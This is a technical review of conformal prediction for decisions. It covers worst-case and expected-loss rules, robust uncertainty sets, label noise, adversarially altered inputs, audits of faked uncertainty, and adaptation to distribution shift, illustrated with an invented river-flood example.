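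*Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026) applies the same scoring idea to decisions that a user makes one after another.

### Minimizing expected loss instead

Someone who trusts the model's probabilities can choose the action with the lowest expected loss. The expected losses for waiting, sandbags and evacuation are 14, 24 and 100 on day A and 165, 66 and 100 on day B. The table compares the rules, again in thousands of euros.

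| Rule | Day A | Expected loss | Day B | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min | Wait | 14 | Evacuate | 100 |
| Wang and Dobriban's rule, α = 0.1 | Sandbags | 24 | Evacuate | 100 |
| Lowest expected loss | Wait | 14 | Sandbags | 66 |

If the probabilities are calibrated, no other rule based on them alone has a lower expected loss. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) proves that acting on the forecasts as if they were correct is the best worst-case policy under a weaker condition. The condition is that the forecasts are right on average among the cases that lead to each action. For the river, this means that floods are as frequent as forecast on the days when the forecasts lead the crew to wait, and that the same is true separately of the days when they lead the crew to sandbag and the days when they lead it to evacuate. The average loss then equals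 the loss the forecasts imply, whatever other errors they contain.

Minimizing expected loss is the better choice when the user makes many similar decisions, can absorb any single loss, and has enough data to check the probabilities near the point where the decision changes. An insurer with thousands of policies may meet all three conditions, but the levee crew probably does not. Sandbags become better than waiting when the chance of a flood exceeds 2.8%, and the crew would need records from several hundred days like A to distinguish a 1.4% chance from a 3% chance. On day A, the expected loss from using sandbags is 10 higher than from waiting if the forecast is right, but 16 lower if the true chance is 5%.

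### Guarantees for each chosen action

A guarantee can hold on average even when one of the actions it covers is dangerous. Suppose the crew evacuates on 500 days, always at the promised loss of 100, and waits on another 500 days, with floods on 80 of them. The promise holds on 92% of all days but on only 84% of the days when the crew waits.

Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee*, require the guarantee to hold separately for each chosen action. This is harder than calibrating for storm days, because widening a day's interval can change the chosen action, which moves the day into a different group. Their method gives each action its own weight on coverage and adjusts all the weights together. The method works only for a limited list of actions. It can also be more cautious than the best policy with the same guarantees,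 because the equivalence between sets and policies now holds in only one direction.

On the X-ray images with α = 0.05, the new method made critical errors in 0.35% of cases, compared with 3.99% for Risk-Averse Calibration. In a test focused on one rare action, the new method raised coverage from 87.1% to 92.7%, which is still below the 95% target.

### When the action changes the outcome

In the example so far, the crew's decision does not affect the river. If the crew opened a relief channel upstream, the peak would change, and an interval based on days with the channel closed would no longer apply. A doctor has the same problem, because a patient's recovery depends on the treatment.

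Zheng and Jin (2026), in *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions*, build a separate prediction set for each action and choose the action whose set has the best worst case. They prove that the sets need the stated coverage only for the outcome of the chosen action. Their method first learns a policy for choosing actions, then fixes it and calibrates the sets on past cases in which people took the action the policy would have chosen. It gives more weight to cases in which that action was unlikely, to correct for how people chose in the past.

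They tested the method on a marketing experiment in which a random two thirds of 64,000 customers received an email. The outcome was whether the customer visited the website. Risk-Averse Calibration, which uses one prediction set for both actions, had more coverage than necessary and guaranteed less utility at every α tested. At low α, its sets more often included a visit for customers it did not select for the email, which reduced the guaranteed utility from 0.40 to 0.25. At high α, it selected fewer customers for the email. In a simulation with 30,000 cases, ignoring the effect of the action instead lowered coverage to slightly below the target.

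These comparisons use promised utility, not the utility that customers' behavior produced. The chosen utilities are also questionable because they rate a customer who visits without an email as a worse result than one who stays away, although such a visit suggests that no email was needed.

### Uncertainty sets in robust optimization

Many decisions concern quantities, such as the height of a barrier or the amount of stock to order, and must satisfy constraints. Robust optimization requires a constraint to hold for every outcome in an uncertainty set U:

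g(y, x) ≤ 0 for all y in U,

where x is the decision and y stands for the uncertain quantities. For a barrier of height x and a river peak y, the constraint is y − x ≤ 0. A barrier as high as the forecast satisfies it on average, but the river would overtop it about half the time. A barrier as high as the upper end of the interval satisfies it for every peak in the interval.

Bertsimas and Boucher (2025), in *From Data to Uncertainty Sets*, let the set contain every outcome whose loss, measured against the model's prediction, is at most ρ. The loss is the function that the model minimized in training. They set ρ to the k-th smallest loss on held-out cases, with the same k as in split conformal prediction. Any decision that satisfies the constraint for the whole set then violates it with a probability of at most α. If the model predicts a mean and a variance for several quantities, the set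 is an ellipsoid:

Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / σᵢ² ≤ ρ.

The shape of the prediction set affects how much margin a safe action needs. Suppose two streams flow into a basin that must hold their combined water, and the errors of the two forecasts are independent and normal, each with a standard deviation of 30,000 m³. If the set is a rectangle made of one interval per stream, each interval needs about 95% coverage for the rectangle to contain both inflows 90% of the time. The basin must then hold 117,000 m³ more than the combined forecast. An ellipse with 90% coverage reduces this margin to 91,000 m³ because it leaves out the corner where both inflows are extremely high.

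Even the ellipse is more cautious than the city asked for. An extra 54,000 m³ would keep the chance of an overflow at 10%, while the ellipse reduces it to 1.6% and the rectangle to 0.3%. Both sets are overcautious because many outcomes outside them, such as two unusually low inflows, do no harm. Bertsimas and Boucher therefore also derived limits on the probability of violating the constraint itself, for quantities that vary independently once the inputs are known. In synthetic stock-ordering, investment and routing problems, their sets had radii as small as a tenth of those from other methods with the same guarantee. But real quantities often rise and fall together, as two streams do in the same storm, and then the tighter limits do not apply.

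### The charge of excessive caution

Critics of worst-case rules argue that they sacrifice too much to avoid unlikely outcomes, and the river example supports this. The 99% interval on day A includes a flood, so both set-based rules lead to evacuation. The expected loss would be 100 instead of 14, to avoid a flood with a probability of 1.4%. Raising the coverage can therefore switch the choice from the action with the lowest expected loss to the one with the highest, even though nothing about the river has changed.

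The X-ray results support the same conclusion. The table shows how often each method in Zhu and colleagues' experiments chose to do nothing or to order more tests, with α = 0.05. The last column gives the average number of diagnoses in the set, out of four.

| Method | Do nothing | More tests | Diagnoses in set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest expected utility | 44% | 54% | – |
| Risk-Averse Calibration | 31% | 68% | 3.25 |
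| Guarantee for each action | 5% | 91% | 3.37 |
| Ordinary conformal sets, score based on the diagnosis's own probability | 5% | 95% | 2.47 |
| Ordinary conformal sets, score based on likelier diagnoses | 12% | 87% | 2.42 |

Zhu and colleagues argue that their stronger guarantee doesn't come from excessive caution, because the average set was only 3.7% larger than with Risk-Averse Calibration. But the share of patients sent for tests rose from 68% to 91%, which probably accounts for much of the fall in critical errors. A hospital could avoid all such errors without a model by testing everyone. Whether 91% is too many depends on the cost of a test, and the utilities came from ChatGPT, not from doctors or patients.

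Sets built for the decision at hand can avoid some of the caution that comes from choosing an action that is safe across an ordinary interval, because they can leave out outcomes that the interval includes. In the X-ray table, Risk-Averse Calibration led to fewer patients being sent for tests than ordinary conformal sets did, even though its sets were larger.

The guarantee requires the remaining caution. Before adopting a rule, the user can estimate the effect of this caution by comparing the rule's average and worst losses on held-out cases with those of the expected-loss rule and of the best fixed action, such as testing every patient. If the fixed action does as well, the sets are too wide to help with the decision.

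## Noisy data and deliberate manipulation

A prediction interval can be too wide to help with a decision only because the records behind it contain errors. In the invented river example, suppose the forecast errors have a standard deviation of 0.3 m, and the gauge that records the peaks adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.4 m. Variances of independent errors add, so the differences between forecasts and gauge readings have a standard deviation of √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 m. A normal 90% interval based on those differences extends 1.645 × 0.5 = 0.82 m to either side of the forecast. This is 2.74 times the standard deviation of the true forecast error, so the interval contains the true level about 99% of the time. An interval of ±0.49 m would contain it 90% of the time.

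The noise can also change the decision. If the forecast is 4.3 m, the true chance of a peak above 5.0 m is 1%, which doesn't justify sending a €50,000 crew to prevent a €1 million flood. Someone who takes 0.5 m as the forecast error calculates an 8% chance and sends the crew. Testing coverage on later readings from the same gauge wouldn't reveal the problem, because the interval contains 90% of those readings.

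### Noise in inputs, training labels and calibration labels

Noise in the inputs, such as errors at an upstream gauge, makes the forecasts less accurate. If the noise follows the same pattern in the calibration cases and the new ones, the cases remain exchangeable, and conformal intervals keep their coverage but become wider. *Conformal Prediction for Astronomy Data with Measurement Error* (Giertych, Williams and Ghosh, 2024) cites a similar result from 1947 for simple linear regression. The intervals become too narrow if the upstream gauge deteriorates after calibration, and wider than necessary if the city replaces it with a better one.

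Data on planets around other stars are harder to handle because the measurement errors differ from planet to planet. Giertych and colleagues divide each squared prediction error by

scatter variance + outcome error variance + slope² × input error variance,

where the slope is the change in the prediction per unit of input. If a 1 m rise upstream raises the river forecast by 1.5 m, an upstream error of 0.2 m has the same effect as an error of 0.3 m in the forecast. The scaled errors are only approximately exchangeable, and the method needs known limits on the variance of each measurement error.

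Noise in the training labels affects the model itself. Random errors make it overestimate the spread, and a systematic error shifts its forecasts. Suppose the gauge read 0.3 m too low throughout the training and calibration periods, with no random error. The forecasts will also be 0.3 m too low, and nothing in the records will show it. An interval of ±0.49 m that should contain the true level 90% of the time will contain it only 74% of the time, and almost all the misses will be peaks above the interval.

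Noise in the calibration labels changes only the threshold. Suppose the model was trained on accurate readings, but the gauge started to read 0.3 m too low just before the calibration period. The forecasts now appear 0.3 m too high, so calibration widens the interval to ±0.69 m, which contains the true level 98% of the time. The faulty gauge therefore causes missed floods if the model was trained on its readings, but only unnecessary caution if the readings affected calibration alone.

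### When label noise makes conformal intervals too wide or too narrow

Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, argue that noisy calibration labels usually make conformal intervals too wide. If peaks become rarer with distance from the forecast, more of them lie just inside the ends of an interval than just outside. Symmetric gauge errors then push more readings out of the interval than into it. To keep 90% of the readings inside, calibration has to widen the interval, which then contains more than 90% of the true peaks. They prove this for conformalized quantile regression, provided the median reading lies between the two predicted quantiles.

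One test used photographs that about 200 people had rated for beauty. The average of all the ratings served as the true label, and the average of ten randomly chosen ratings served as the noisy one. Intervals calibrated on the noisy averages were wider and contained more than 90% of the true averages. In an image classification test, the noisy labels came from one person, who disagreed with the majority of about 50 people on roughly 5% of images. Using these noisy labels for calibration raised coverage from 90% to about 93%.

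Intervals become too narrow when noise makes the recorded errors smaller than the real ones. If a technician distrusts surprising readings and moves each one halfway toward the forecast, an interval that contains 90% of the altered readings contains only 59% of the true peaks. In simulations by Einbinder and colleagues, coverage fell below 90% when noise pulled the outcomes toward their average. Noise that always raised the outcomes also reduced coverage, except when the model had trained on clean labels, which fits the example of the faulty gauge.

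Coverage also fell in a classification test where noise changed some labels from the rarest class to the most common one. This can happen in medicine when doctors miss a rare disease and record the patient as healthy. The final version of the paper, *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction* (Einbinder et al., 2024), extends the results to methods that control an average loss. These methods are also cautious if the noise makes the labels more variable.

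### Correcting for label noise

If only a few labels are wrong, a simple correction protects coverage whatever the pattern of errors. For example, if at most 2% of labels are wrong, a user who wants to cover 90% of the true labels can calibrate for 92% coverage of the recorded ones. Intervals that miss at most 8% of the recorded labels can miss at most 8% + 2% = 10% of the true ones. The correction does not help with a river gauge, because nearly every reading is slightly off.

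*Efficient Conformal Prediction for Regression Models Under Label Noise* (Cohen, Goldberger and Tirer, 2025) presents a correction for continuous outcomes. The method starts with the threshold calculated from the noisy labels and lowers it in small steps. At each step, it estimates the coverage of the true labels by deconvolution, which reverses the blurring caused by noise of a known size. It stops at the last threshold with an estimated coverage of at least 90%.

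The researchers tested this on networks that estimate age from X-rays. They added noise to the calibration ages, and the noise had a standard deviation one fifth that of the ages. Widths in the table are multiples of the standard deviation of the ages.

| Calibration | Coverage, chest | Width, chest | Coverage, hand | Width, hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True ages | 90.0% | 0.58 | 90.1% | 0.66 |
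| Noisy ages, uncorrected | 96.1% | 0.95 | 94.1% | 0.94 |
| Corrected, right noise level | 90.6% | 0.67 | 90.1% | 0.74 |
| Corrected, noise level 25% too low | 91.5% | 0.71 | 90.8% | 0.79 |
| Corrected, noise level 25% too high | 88.5% | 0.60 | 89.7% | 0.60 |

The correction brought coverage close to 90% even when the assumed noise level was wrong. The interval widths are harder to interpret. With the same network, width should be proportional to the threshold, but on the hand X-rays, compared with using true ages, the correction raised the threshold by only 1% and widened the intervals by 12%. The practical version of the correction relies on approximations, so it lacks the coverage guarantee of ordinary conformal prediction.

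Cohen and colleagues estimate the noise level from the network's smallest predicted variances, assuming that some cases are so easy that label noise accounts for almost all their variance. Their estimates were 0.205 and 0.314 when the true noise levels were 0.2 and 0.3. A river may have no days that are this easy to predict. With normal errors, the city could instead subtract the gauge's variance from the total variance, which gives a standard deviation of √(0.5² − 0.4²) = 0.3 m. If it assumed a gauge error of 0.45 m instead of 0.4 m, it would get 0.22 m, and its 90% intervals would contain only 77% of true river levels. When the city is unsure of the gauge error, it should assume a smaller one, which makes the intervals wider.

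For classification with a known rate of random label errors, *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) estimates the score each true label would have had and sets the threshold from these estimates. *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (2026) points out that a similar method for thresholds that the user updates with each new outcome also needs to know the noise level. *Label Noise Cleaning for Supervised Classification via Bernoulli Random Sampling* (2026) instead cleans the calibration labels first. In its tests with 500 to 9,500 calibration images, the cleaned labels always gave smaller prediction sets than the noisy ones.

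Using several sensors doesn't remove the need for true values. *Neural Conjugate Aggregation* (2026) compares ways to calibrate intervals when the user has only biased sensors. Intervals calibrated on values drawn from the sensor readings were much too wide, and those calibrated on readings corrected for bias covered too few true values on some datasets. For the levee, surveyed high-water marks from a few dozen floods might therefore be more useful than thousands of gauge readings.

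### Giving noisy training cases less influence

A network that predicts its own variance automatically gives noisy training cases less influence. The gradient of its loss with respect to the forecast μ is

−(y − μ)/σ²,

so each case pulls the forecast toward its outcome with a strength equal to its error divided by its predicted variance. Suppose the forecast is wrong by 0.5 m on two days, and the network predicts σ = 0.1 m for one and σ = 1 m for the other. The pulls are 50 and 0.5. This is useful if the large σ reflects an unreliable gauge.

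But the network may also predict a large σ for a case that is hard but not noisy. Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, explain how this can stop the network from learning. During training, the predicted variance tends to match the squared error, so a case with error e has a pull of about e/e² = 1/e. An error of 0.1 m then has a pull of 10 and an error of 1 m has a pull of 1, compared with 0.1 and 1 in ordinary squared-error training. As a result, the network keeps improving on cases it already predicts well, while the hard cases lose influence.

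Seitzer and colleagues demonstrated this with a sine wave that had almost no noise. A network trained with squared error found the best fit within 100,000 updates, but one trained with the variance loss still fitted part of the wave badly after 10 million and treated the misfit as noise. In a dataset about predicting physical motion, training with the variance loss neglected the most important cases, because those contained the hardest interactions to predict. For the levee, the neglected cases could be the heaviest storms.

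Their remedy, called β-NLL, multiplies each case's loss by (σ²)^β and treats this factor as a constant when calculating the gradient. The pull becomes

(y − μ)/(σ²)^(1−β).

With β = 0, which is the original loss, the day with σ of 0.1 m has 100 times the pull of the day with σ of 1 m. The ratio falls to 10 with β = 0.5 and to 1 with β = 1, which gives the same pulls as squared error but still trains the variance. Seitzer and colleagues generally got the best balance between accurate forecasts and accurate probabilities with β = 0.5. They emphasize that no setting suits every task, because the user has to decide whether uncertain cases are noisy or important. The method is still in use, for example in the forecasting paper *Halo* (2026).

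The remedy improves the forecasts but may leave the variance too small. *Cross-Fitting for Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) tried it with β = 1 on networks that infer a simulation's settings from its output. The networks remained overconfident because they learned the variance from errors on the same cases that had trained the mean. Learning the variance from errors on held-out cases improved the probabilities more than ten times as much as the remedy did.

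*Beyond Homoscedasticity* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives extra weight to cases that are both rare and uncertain, and trains the variance with a separate loss. On two collections of face photographs and one of protein variants, this gave the lowest errors for the rarest cases on two of three measures. It could make predictions worse if the rare cases are mislabeled, because the wrong labels would also get extra weight.

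Hutterer (2025) reports in *Can AI get the right answer from noisy data?* that researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory deliberately mislabelled data and found that labelling errors mattered more at the extremes of the distribution than in the middle. They recommend checking the labels of unusual cases. A river forecaster could check the readings for the highest recorded peaks before deciding how much weight to give them.

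### Mistakes hidden by wrong labels

Noisy labels also make it hard to tell which predictions are wrong. In *Regretful Decisions Under Label Noise*, Nagaraj, Liu and colleagues (2025) call a prediction regretful if an error in the recorded label makes a wrong prediction look correct or a correct one look wrong. For example, a model may predict that a patient has no cancer, and the prediction matches the patient's record only because a doctor overlooked the tumor.

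The study used five clinical datasets with 3,456 to 62,916 cases, including two about shock, one about lung cancer and one about mortality. The researchers treated the original labels as true and changed 5%, 20% or 40% of the positive ones to negative. They then trained models with and without methods that account for label noise.

Allowing for the noise made the models more accurate. In the mortality data with 40% noise, it reduced the error rate of logistic regression from 33.2% to 19.4%. The share of regretful predictions stayed at 19.5% because, with yes-or-no labels, a prediction is regretful exactly when its recorded label is wrong, whatever the model predicts. A more useful measure, the share of predictions that looked correct but were wrong, fell from 17.3% to 5.8%.

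To estimate which individual predictions are likely to be mistakes, Nagaraj and colleagues use four steps:

1. Calculate the chance that each label is wrong. If 50 of 100 patients have a disease and 20% of their labels change to negative, the data contain 60 negative labels, of which 10 are wrong. Each negative label then has a 17% chance of being wrong.
2. Reverse labels at random with these chances to create a dataset that could be the true one. Discard it if the share of reversed labels is far from the expected share.
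3. Train a new model on this dataset and note where its predictions differ from the dataset's labels.
4. Repeat this many times. A patient's ambiguity is the share of repetitions in which the prediction and the label differ.

The researchers then withheld the most ambiguous 40% of predictions in one of the shock datasets with 20% noise. Among the rest, the error rate was 6.6% lower and the share of regretful predictions was 5.9% lower than when they used the model's own probabilities to choose which predictions to withhold. In the same dataset with 40% noise, removing the most ambiguous 20% of training cases reduced the error on clean test cases by 14.9% compared with a baseline.

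Calculating ambiguity for a new patient requires a label, such as the result of a cheap but unreliable test. Without one, a hospital could measure how often the retrained models disagree with the original model. Nagaraj and colleagues used this disagreement to choose among laboratory experiments searching for DNA segments that regulate genes. Withholding 20% of the candidates raised the success rate by 10.7% compared with using the model's probabilities.

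The main limitation is that the user must know how the noise arises. In the clinical tests, the researchers added the noise themselves, so they knew how it arose. A hospital might not know how often its doctors overlook a disease, or whether they overlook it more often in some groups of patients.

### Altered inputs and certified sets

Someone may also alter inputs deliberately. A small change to a sensor reading or an image can shift a prediction while its interval stays narrow, so the user relies on a wrong answer. It can also widen the interval and lead the user to withhold a correct answer. The usual conformal guarantee does not cover altered cases, because they are not exchangeable with the calibration cases.

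Certified robust conformal prediction requires

P(Y ∈ C(X̃)) ≥ 1 − α for every altered input X̃ within a distance ε of X.

*Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (Massena, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) describes how to build such sets. For each possible outcome, the user calculates a lower bound on its score over all inputs within ε of the one received. The set contains every outcome whose lower bound is at most the usual threshold q. With probability at least 1 − α, the true outcome's score at the original input is at most q. Because the original input is within ε of the one received, the true outcome's lower bound is then also at most q, so the set contains it.

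Suppose the river forecast changes by at most 2 m for every 1 m change in the upstream reading, and nobody can alter that reading by more than 5 cm without detection. The forecast can then shift by up to 10 cm, so the certified interval for day A widens from ±0.6 m to ±0.7 m and runs from 3.5 to 4.9 m. If undetected changes can reach 20 cm, the interval runs from 3.2 to 5.2 m and now includes flood levels.

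Tight bounds are hard to find for neural networks. Smoothing methods average the score over many copies of the input with random noise, because this average changes only gradually as the input changes. This takes many runs of the model and much more memory. Verification software calculates bounds from the network's structure, but the computation it needs grows quadratically with the number of neurons and layers, and the bounds are often loose. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) reduces smoothing to one noisy copy per input, but its guarantee fails if the noise is fixed and an attacker can adapt to it.

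Massena and colleagues use networks whose outputs cannot change faster than a known rate, as in the river example. In image classification tests, their method added almost no computing time and gave smaller prediction sets than earlier methods. It works best with networks designed for the purpose, so an organization might have to replace its existing model.

A user who finds certified sets too wide can keep the ordinary intervals and audit how far an attack could reduce their coverage. For each case in a fresh dataset, the auditor calculates an upper bound on the true outcome's score after any change up to ε, then counts how many bounds are at or below q. On days like A, shifting the forecast by up to 10 cm could reduce coverage from 90% to 83% at worst, and a shift of up to 40 cm could reduce it to 42%. The audit by Massena and colleagues gives a lower limit on coverage that holds with a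 chosen confidence for all sizes of attack at once, but it needs data separate from the calibration set. Massena and colleagues also found an error similar to overfitting in the guarantees of two earlier papers.

An attacker could also falsify calibration records. If at most m records could be false, the user can take the (k + m)-th smallest score as the threshold instead of the k-th. At least k of the k + m smallest scores are genuine, so the threshold cannot be lower than it would be with the original records. With the 19 river peaks and one possible false record, the user would take the largest error, just as when guarding against an unlucky calibration set.

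None of these defences stops an attacker from widening the intervals. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work in which outsiders made a model abstain on many cases, which degraded the service or increased the need for expensive human review. Organizations that use abstention should therefore investigate sudden increases in abstentions.

### Operators that fake uncertainty

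Rabanser warned in a thesis that the organization running a model can also misuse abstention. A lender that wants to avoid certain applicants could make its model report low confidence for them and send them into a long review without formally rejecting them. An audit of accuracy alone would not detect this, because the model's most likely answers can stay correct. The thesis extends the manipulation to regression models.

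A calibration audit can detect such manipulation by comparing the model's confidence with its accuracy on a reference dataset. Suppose 40 of 2,000 reference cases come from the targeted group, and the model reports 60% confidence for each but is right in 38. If 60% were the correct probability, it would be right in about 24, give or take 3. This is strong evidence of a problem, but it adds only 0.7 percentage points to the average gap between confidence and accuracy across all 2,000 cases. The auditor should therefore check groups and confidence bands separately.

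The lender could still cheat by inventing confidence scores for the audit. Rabanser and colleagues' Confidential Guardian method prevents this with zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to prove a statement without revealing anything else. The lender proves that the scores come from its actual model and that the calibration error on the auditor's data is below a public limit. The auditor learns nothing about the model's parameters or training data beyond what the result implies. Proving that the lender trained the model honestly would be a more direct safeguard, but current methods are practical only for simple models.

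The proof guarantees only that the calculation is correct. The reference dataset may still be unsuitable, and a model can pass the audit if the dataset contains no cases from the targeted group. A failed audit also does not prove intent, because intervals can have coverage far above their stated level whether they were deliberately widened or sized on noisy data, as with the river gauge. An auditor who finds such an excess needs to check the quality of the operator's calibration data and whether the excess is limited to people the operator has a reason to turn away.

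## Keeping intervals valid when conditions change

Conformal prediction sizes an interval from past errors, so the interval keeps its stated coverage only while new errors resemble the old ones. In the invented river example, an interval of ±0.6 m contains 90% of the peaks on days like A. Suppose builders narrow the floodplain, so the same rain produces peaks 0.4 m higher. The model's forecasts and intervals stay the same, but the intervals now contain only about 70% of peaks, and almost all the peaks they miss are above the upper end.

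Here the relation between inputs and outcome has changed. The inputs can also change while that relation stays the same, for instance if storms become more frequent but a storm of a given size still produces the same peak. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) calls this covariate shift. Coverage falls if the model makes larger errors on the inputs that have become more common.

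A forecaster can see a change in the inputs as soon as new inputs arrive, and can correct the intervals without waiting for outcomes. A change in the relation between inputs and outcomes shows up only in the outcomes, so that correction has to wait for them. When both changes happen at once, the intervals need both corrections.

### Weighting calibration cases when the inputs change

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give calibration cases more influence if their inputs are typical of the new cases. The weight w(x) is the frequency of inputs x among new cases divided by their frequency among calibration cases. Each calibration case i then gets the share

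pᵢ = w(Xᵢ) / (w(X₁) + … + w(Xₙ) + w(x)),

where x stands for the new case's inputs. The new case also gets a share, w(x) divided by the same total. Its error is still unknown, so the method treats it as infinitely large. The threshold is the smallest calibration error at which the shares of all errors up to that size add up to at least 1 − α.

If only the inputs have changed, each case's share equals the probability that it is the new case. The argument for ordinary split conformal prediction therefore still applies, and average coverage is guaranteed to be at least 1 − α.

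Suppose 10 of 100 calibration days had storms, and the model is always less accurate in storms, so the ten largest errors are all from storm days. The ordinary 90% threshold is the 91st smallest error, which is the smallest storm error. Intervals using this threshold cover every calm day but have only a 1/11 chance of covering a new storm day. If the share of storm days rises from 10% to 30%, coverage falls from 91% to 73%.

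Weighting counts each storm day as 0.3/0.1 = 3 and each calm day as 0.7/0.9 = 0.78. When the new day is a storm, the weights total 103, so at most 10% of that weight, or 10.3, can lie above the threshold. The new storm takes up 3, which leaves room for two earlier storms. The threshold is therefore the third largest error, which covers a new storm with probability 8/11 and brings overall coverage to 92%.

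The user can estimate the weights by training a classifier to distinguish calibration inputs from new ones. If the classifier assigns a day probability p of being new, that day's weight is proportional to p/(1 − p). This method requires many new inputs, but the user doesn't need to know their outcomes.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections. They fitted a linear regression and shifted the test inputs by drawing some cases more often than others. Over 5,000 random splits, ordinary 90% intervals covered 90.2% of the original test cases but only 82.2% of the shifted ones. Weighted intervals covered 90.8% of the shifted cases with the true weights and 91.0% with estimated ones.

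Weighting made coverage vary more from split to split, because a few heavily weighted cases determined the threshold. A common estimate of the effective sample size is (Σw)²/Σw². In the storm example, this gives 69, so the 100 calibration days provide about as much information as 69 equally weighted ones.

### When the weights are uncertain

Errors in the weights cause errors in coverage. If the forecaster thinks storms make up 20% of days when they really make up 30%, the threshold for a new storm is the fifth largest error instead of the third largest, and overall coverage is 86%. The choice of classifier also affects interval length. In the wing-section test, random forests sometimes gave much longer intervals than logistic regression, and the researchers had to limit the forests' probabilities to between 1% and 99% to avoid infinite weights.

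Jonkers and Ziegel add a margin for this kind of error. They put a lower and an upper limit on each weight and call the set of permitted weights a weight-uncertainty box. They then calculate the most cautious result that any weights in the box could give. If the forecaster knows only that storms make up between 20% and 40% of days, the weight of a storm day lies between 2 and 4, and the threshold for a new storm rises to the second largest error.

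The method produces a band of possible probability distributions, from which the user can read off an interval. If the box contains all the true weights with a probability of 95%, the band contains a calibrated forecast with at least the same probability. In simulations with five inputs, a version based on forecast errors had the following coverage for 90% intervals:

| Weights | Coverage |
|---|---|
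| None | 83.3% |
| True | 90.7% |
| Estimated | 91.3% |
| Estimated, with weight uncertainty | 95.3% |

The extra caution makes the intervals wider than necessary when the estimated weights are good, as they were here. Jonkers and Ziegel recommend using the estimated weights for the forecast itself and the wider band mainly to show how uncertain that forecast is. The limits on the weights must hold for all the weights at once, and those used in their experiments do so with the stated confidence only as the sample grows.

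They also tested ordinary weighting on the design of virus shells for gene therapy, where a model's predictions determine which sequences researchers examine next. The more strongly the design process favored sequences with high predicted quality, the less the new sequences resembled the 10,000 calibration sequences. Coverage stayed close to 90% or slightly above for weighted intervals but fell below 90% for unweighted ones. At the strongest setting, few calibration sequences had much weight, and the weighted intervals became much wider.

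### Why intervals can stay narrow on unfamiliar inputs

In the wing-section test, the ordinary intervals' coverage was 8 percentage points lower for the shifted cases than for the original ones, but the intervals were just as long. The procedure set the threshold from the calibration set and did not adjust it when the inputs changed.

Scaling the interval by a predicted spread helps only if the model predicts a larger spread for unfamiliar inputs. In the engineering tests by Lawal and colleagues, neither tree-based models nor ensembles widened their intervals enough.

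Weighted conformal prediction can warn the user in such cases by giving an infinitely wide interval. With 100 calibration days, this happens to a 90% interval when that kind of day has become more than about 11 times as common, because the day being predicted then has over 10% of the total weight. But if the calibration set contains nothing like the new storm, there is no sound way to estimate its weight. The user should therefore check whether the inputs are familiar before looking at the width of the interval. A hospital system that rejects unfamiliar patients applies the same principle.

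### Adjusting the interval after each outcome

Weighting inputs cannot correct for a narrower floodplain, because the rainfall may look the same as before. Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced, uses the outcomes instead. After each outcome, it updates the miss rate used to build the next interval:

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − miss(t)).

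Here α is the target miss rate, α(t) is the working level at step t, and miss(t) is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. The step size γ determines how strongly the method reacts.

With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.02, a miss lowers the working level from 0.1 to 0.1 + 0.02 × (0.1 − 1) = 0.082, so the next interval has a nominal coverage of 91.8%. A success raises the level by 0.002. Nine successes cancel one miss, so the level stays roughly constant only if about 10% of intervals miss.

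The long-run guarantee requires no assumptions about the data. After T steps, the observed miss rate differs from α by at most

(max{α(1), 1 − α(1)} + γ) / (Tγ).

For a starting level of 0.1 and 1,000 steps, this is (0.9 + 0.02)/(1,000 × 0.02) = 0.046, or 4.6 percentage points. A daily river forecast takes almost three years to reach 1,000 steps.

The proof adds up the updates to show that the total change in the working level is 0.02 × (100 − number of misses). The level stays between −0.02 and 1.02, because a level below zero gives an infinite interval, which cannot miss, and a level above 1 gives an empty interval, which always misses. The number of misses must therefore be between 54 and 106. With this starting level, the guarantee limits too many misses much more tightly than too few.

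A larger γ adapts faster but makes the intervals less stable. Gibbs and Candès derived an upper limit on the typical coverage error at a single step. This limit is lowest when γ is the square root of twice the average change in the ideal working level per step. For a river forecast whose ideal working level changes by an average of 0.0002 a day, γ would be 0.02, but nobody knows that average in advance.

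They tested the method with γ = 0.005 on the daily volatility of 12 stocks. With a fixed level, coverage over two-year periods was far from 90% for some stocks, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive level kept coverage about as close to 90% as would be expected from chance variation alone. The choice of score still mattered, as coverage varied much more when they used plain errors instead of dividing them by the predicted volatility.

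Another test used vote predictions for about 3,000 US counties in the 2020 election, with the counties reporting from east to west. Coverage dropped at each change of time zone when the intervals used a fixed level, but stayed near 90% when they were adaptive.

### The objection that useless intervals can meet the guarantee

A forecaster could meet the long-run guarantee by reporting every possible river level on nine days out of every ten and an empty interval on the tenth. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) therefore describes coverage averaged over time as a weaker guarantee than the usual one. Adaptive conformal inference can also produce useless intervals. Six misses in a row lower the working level from 0.1 to −0.008, and the next intervals are infinitely wide until enough successes raise it again.

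Gibbs and Candès partly answer this, because their limit on the coverage error at a single step is small when conditions change slowly. Liang, Ren and Chen (2026) use a different measure of success in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*. They calculate the gap between actual and intended coverage at each step, given the past data, and call the sum of the gaps' sizes the regret. The alternating forecaster has a gap of 10 percentage points on nine days and 90 on the tenth, an average of 18 per day. Gaps in opposite directions cannot cancel, so a low regret also implies good average coverage.

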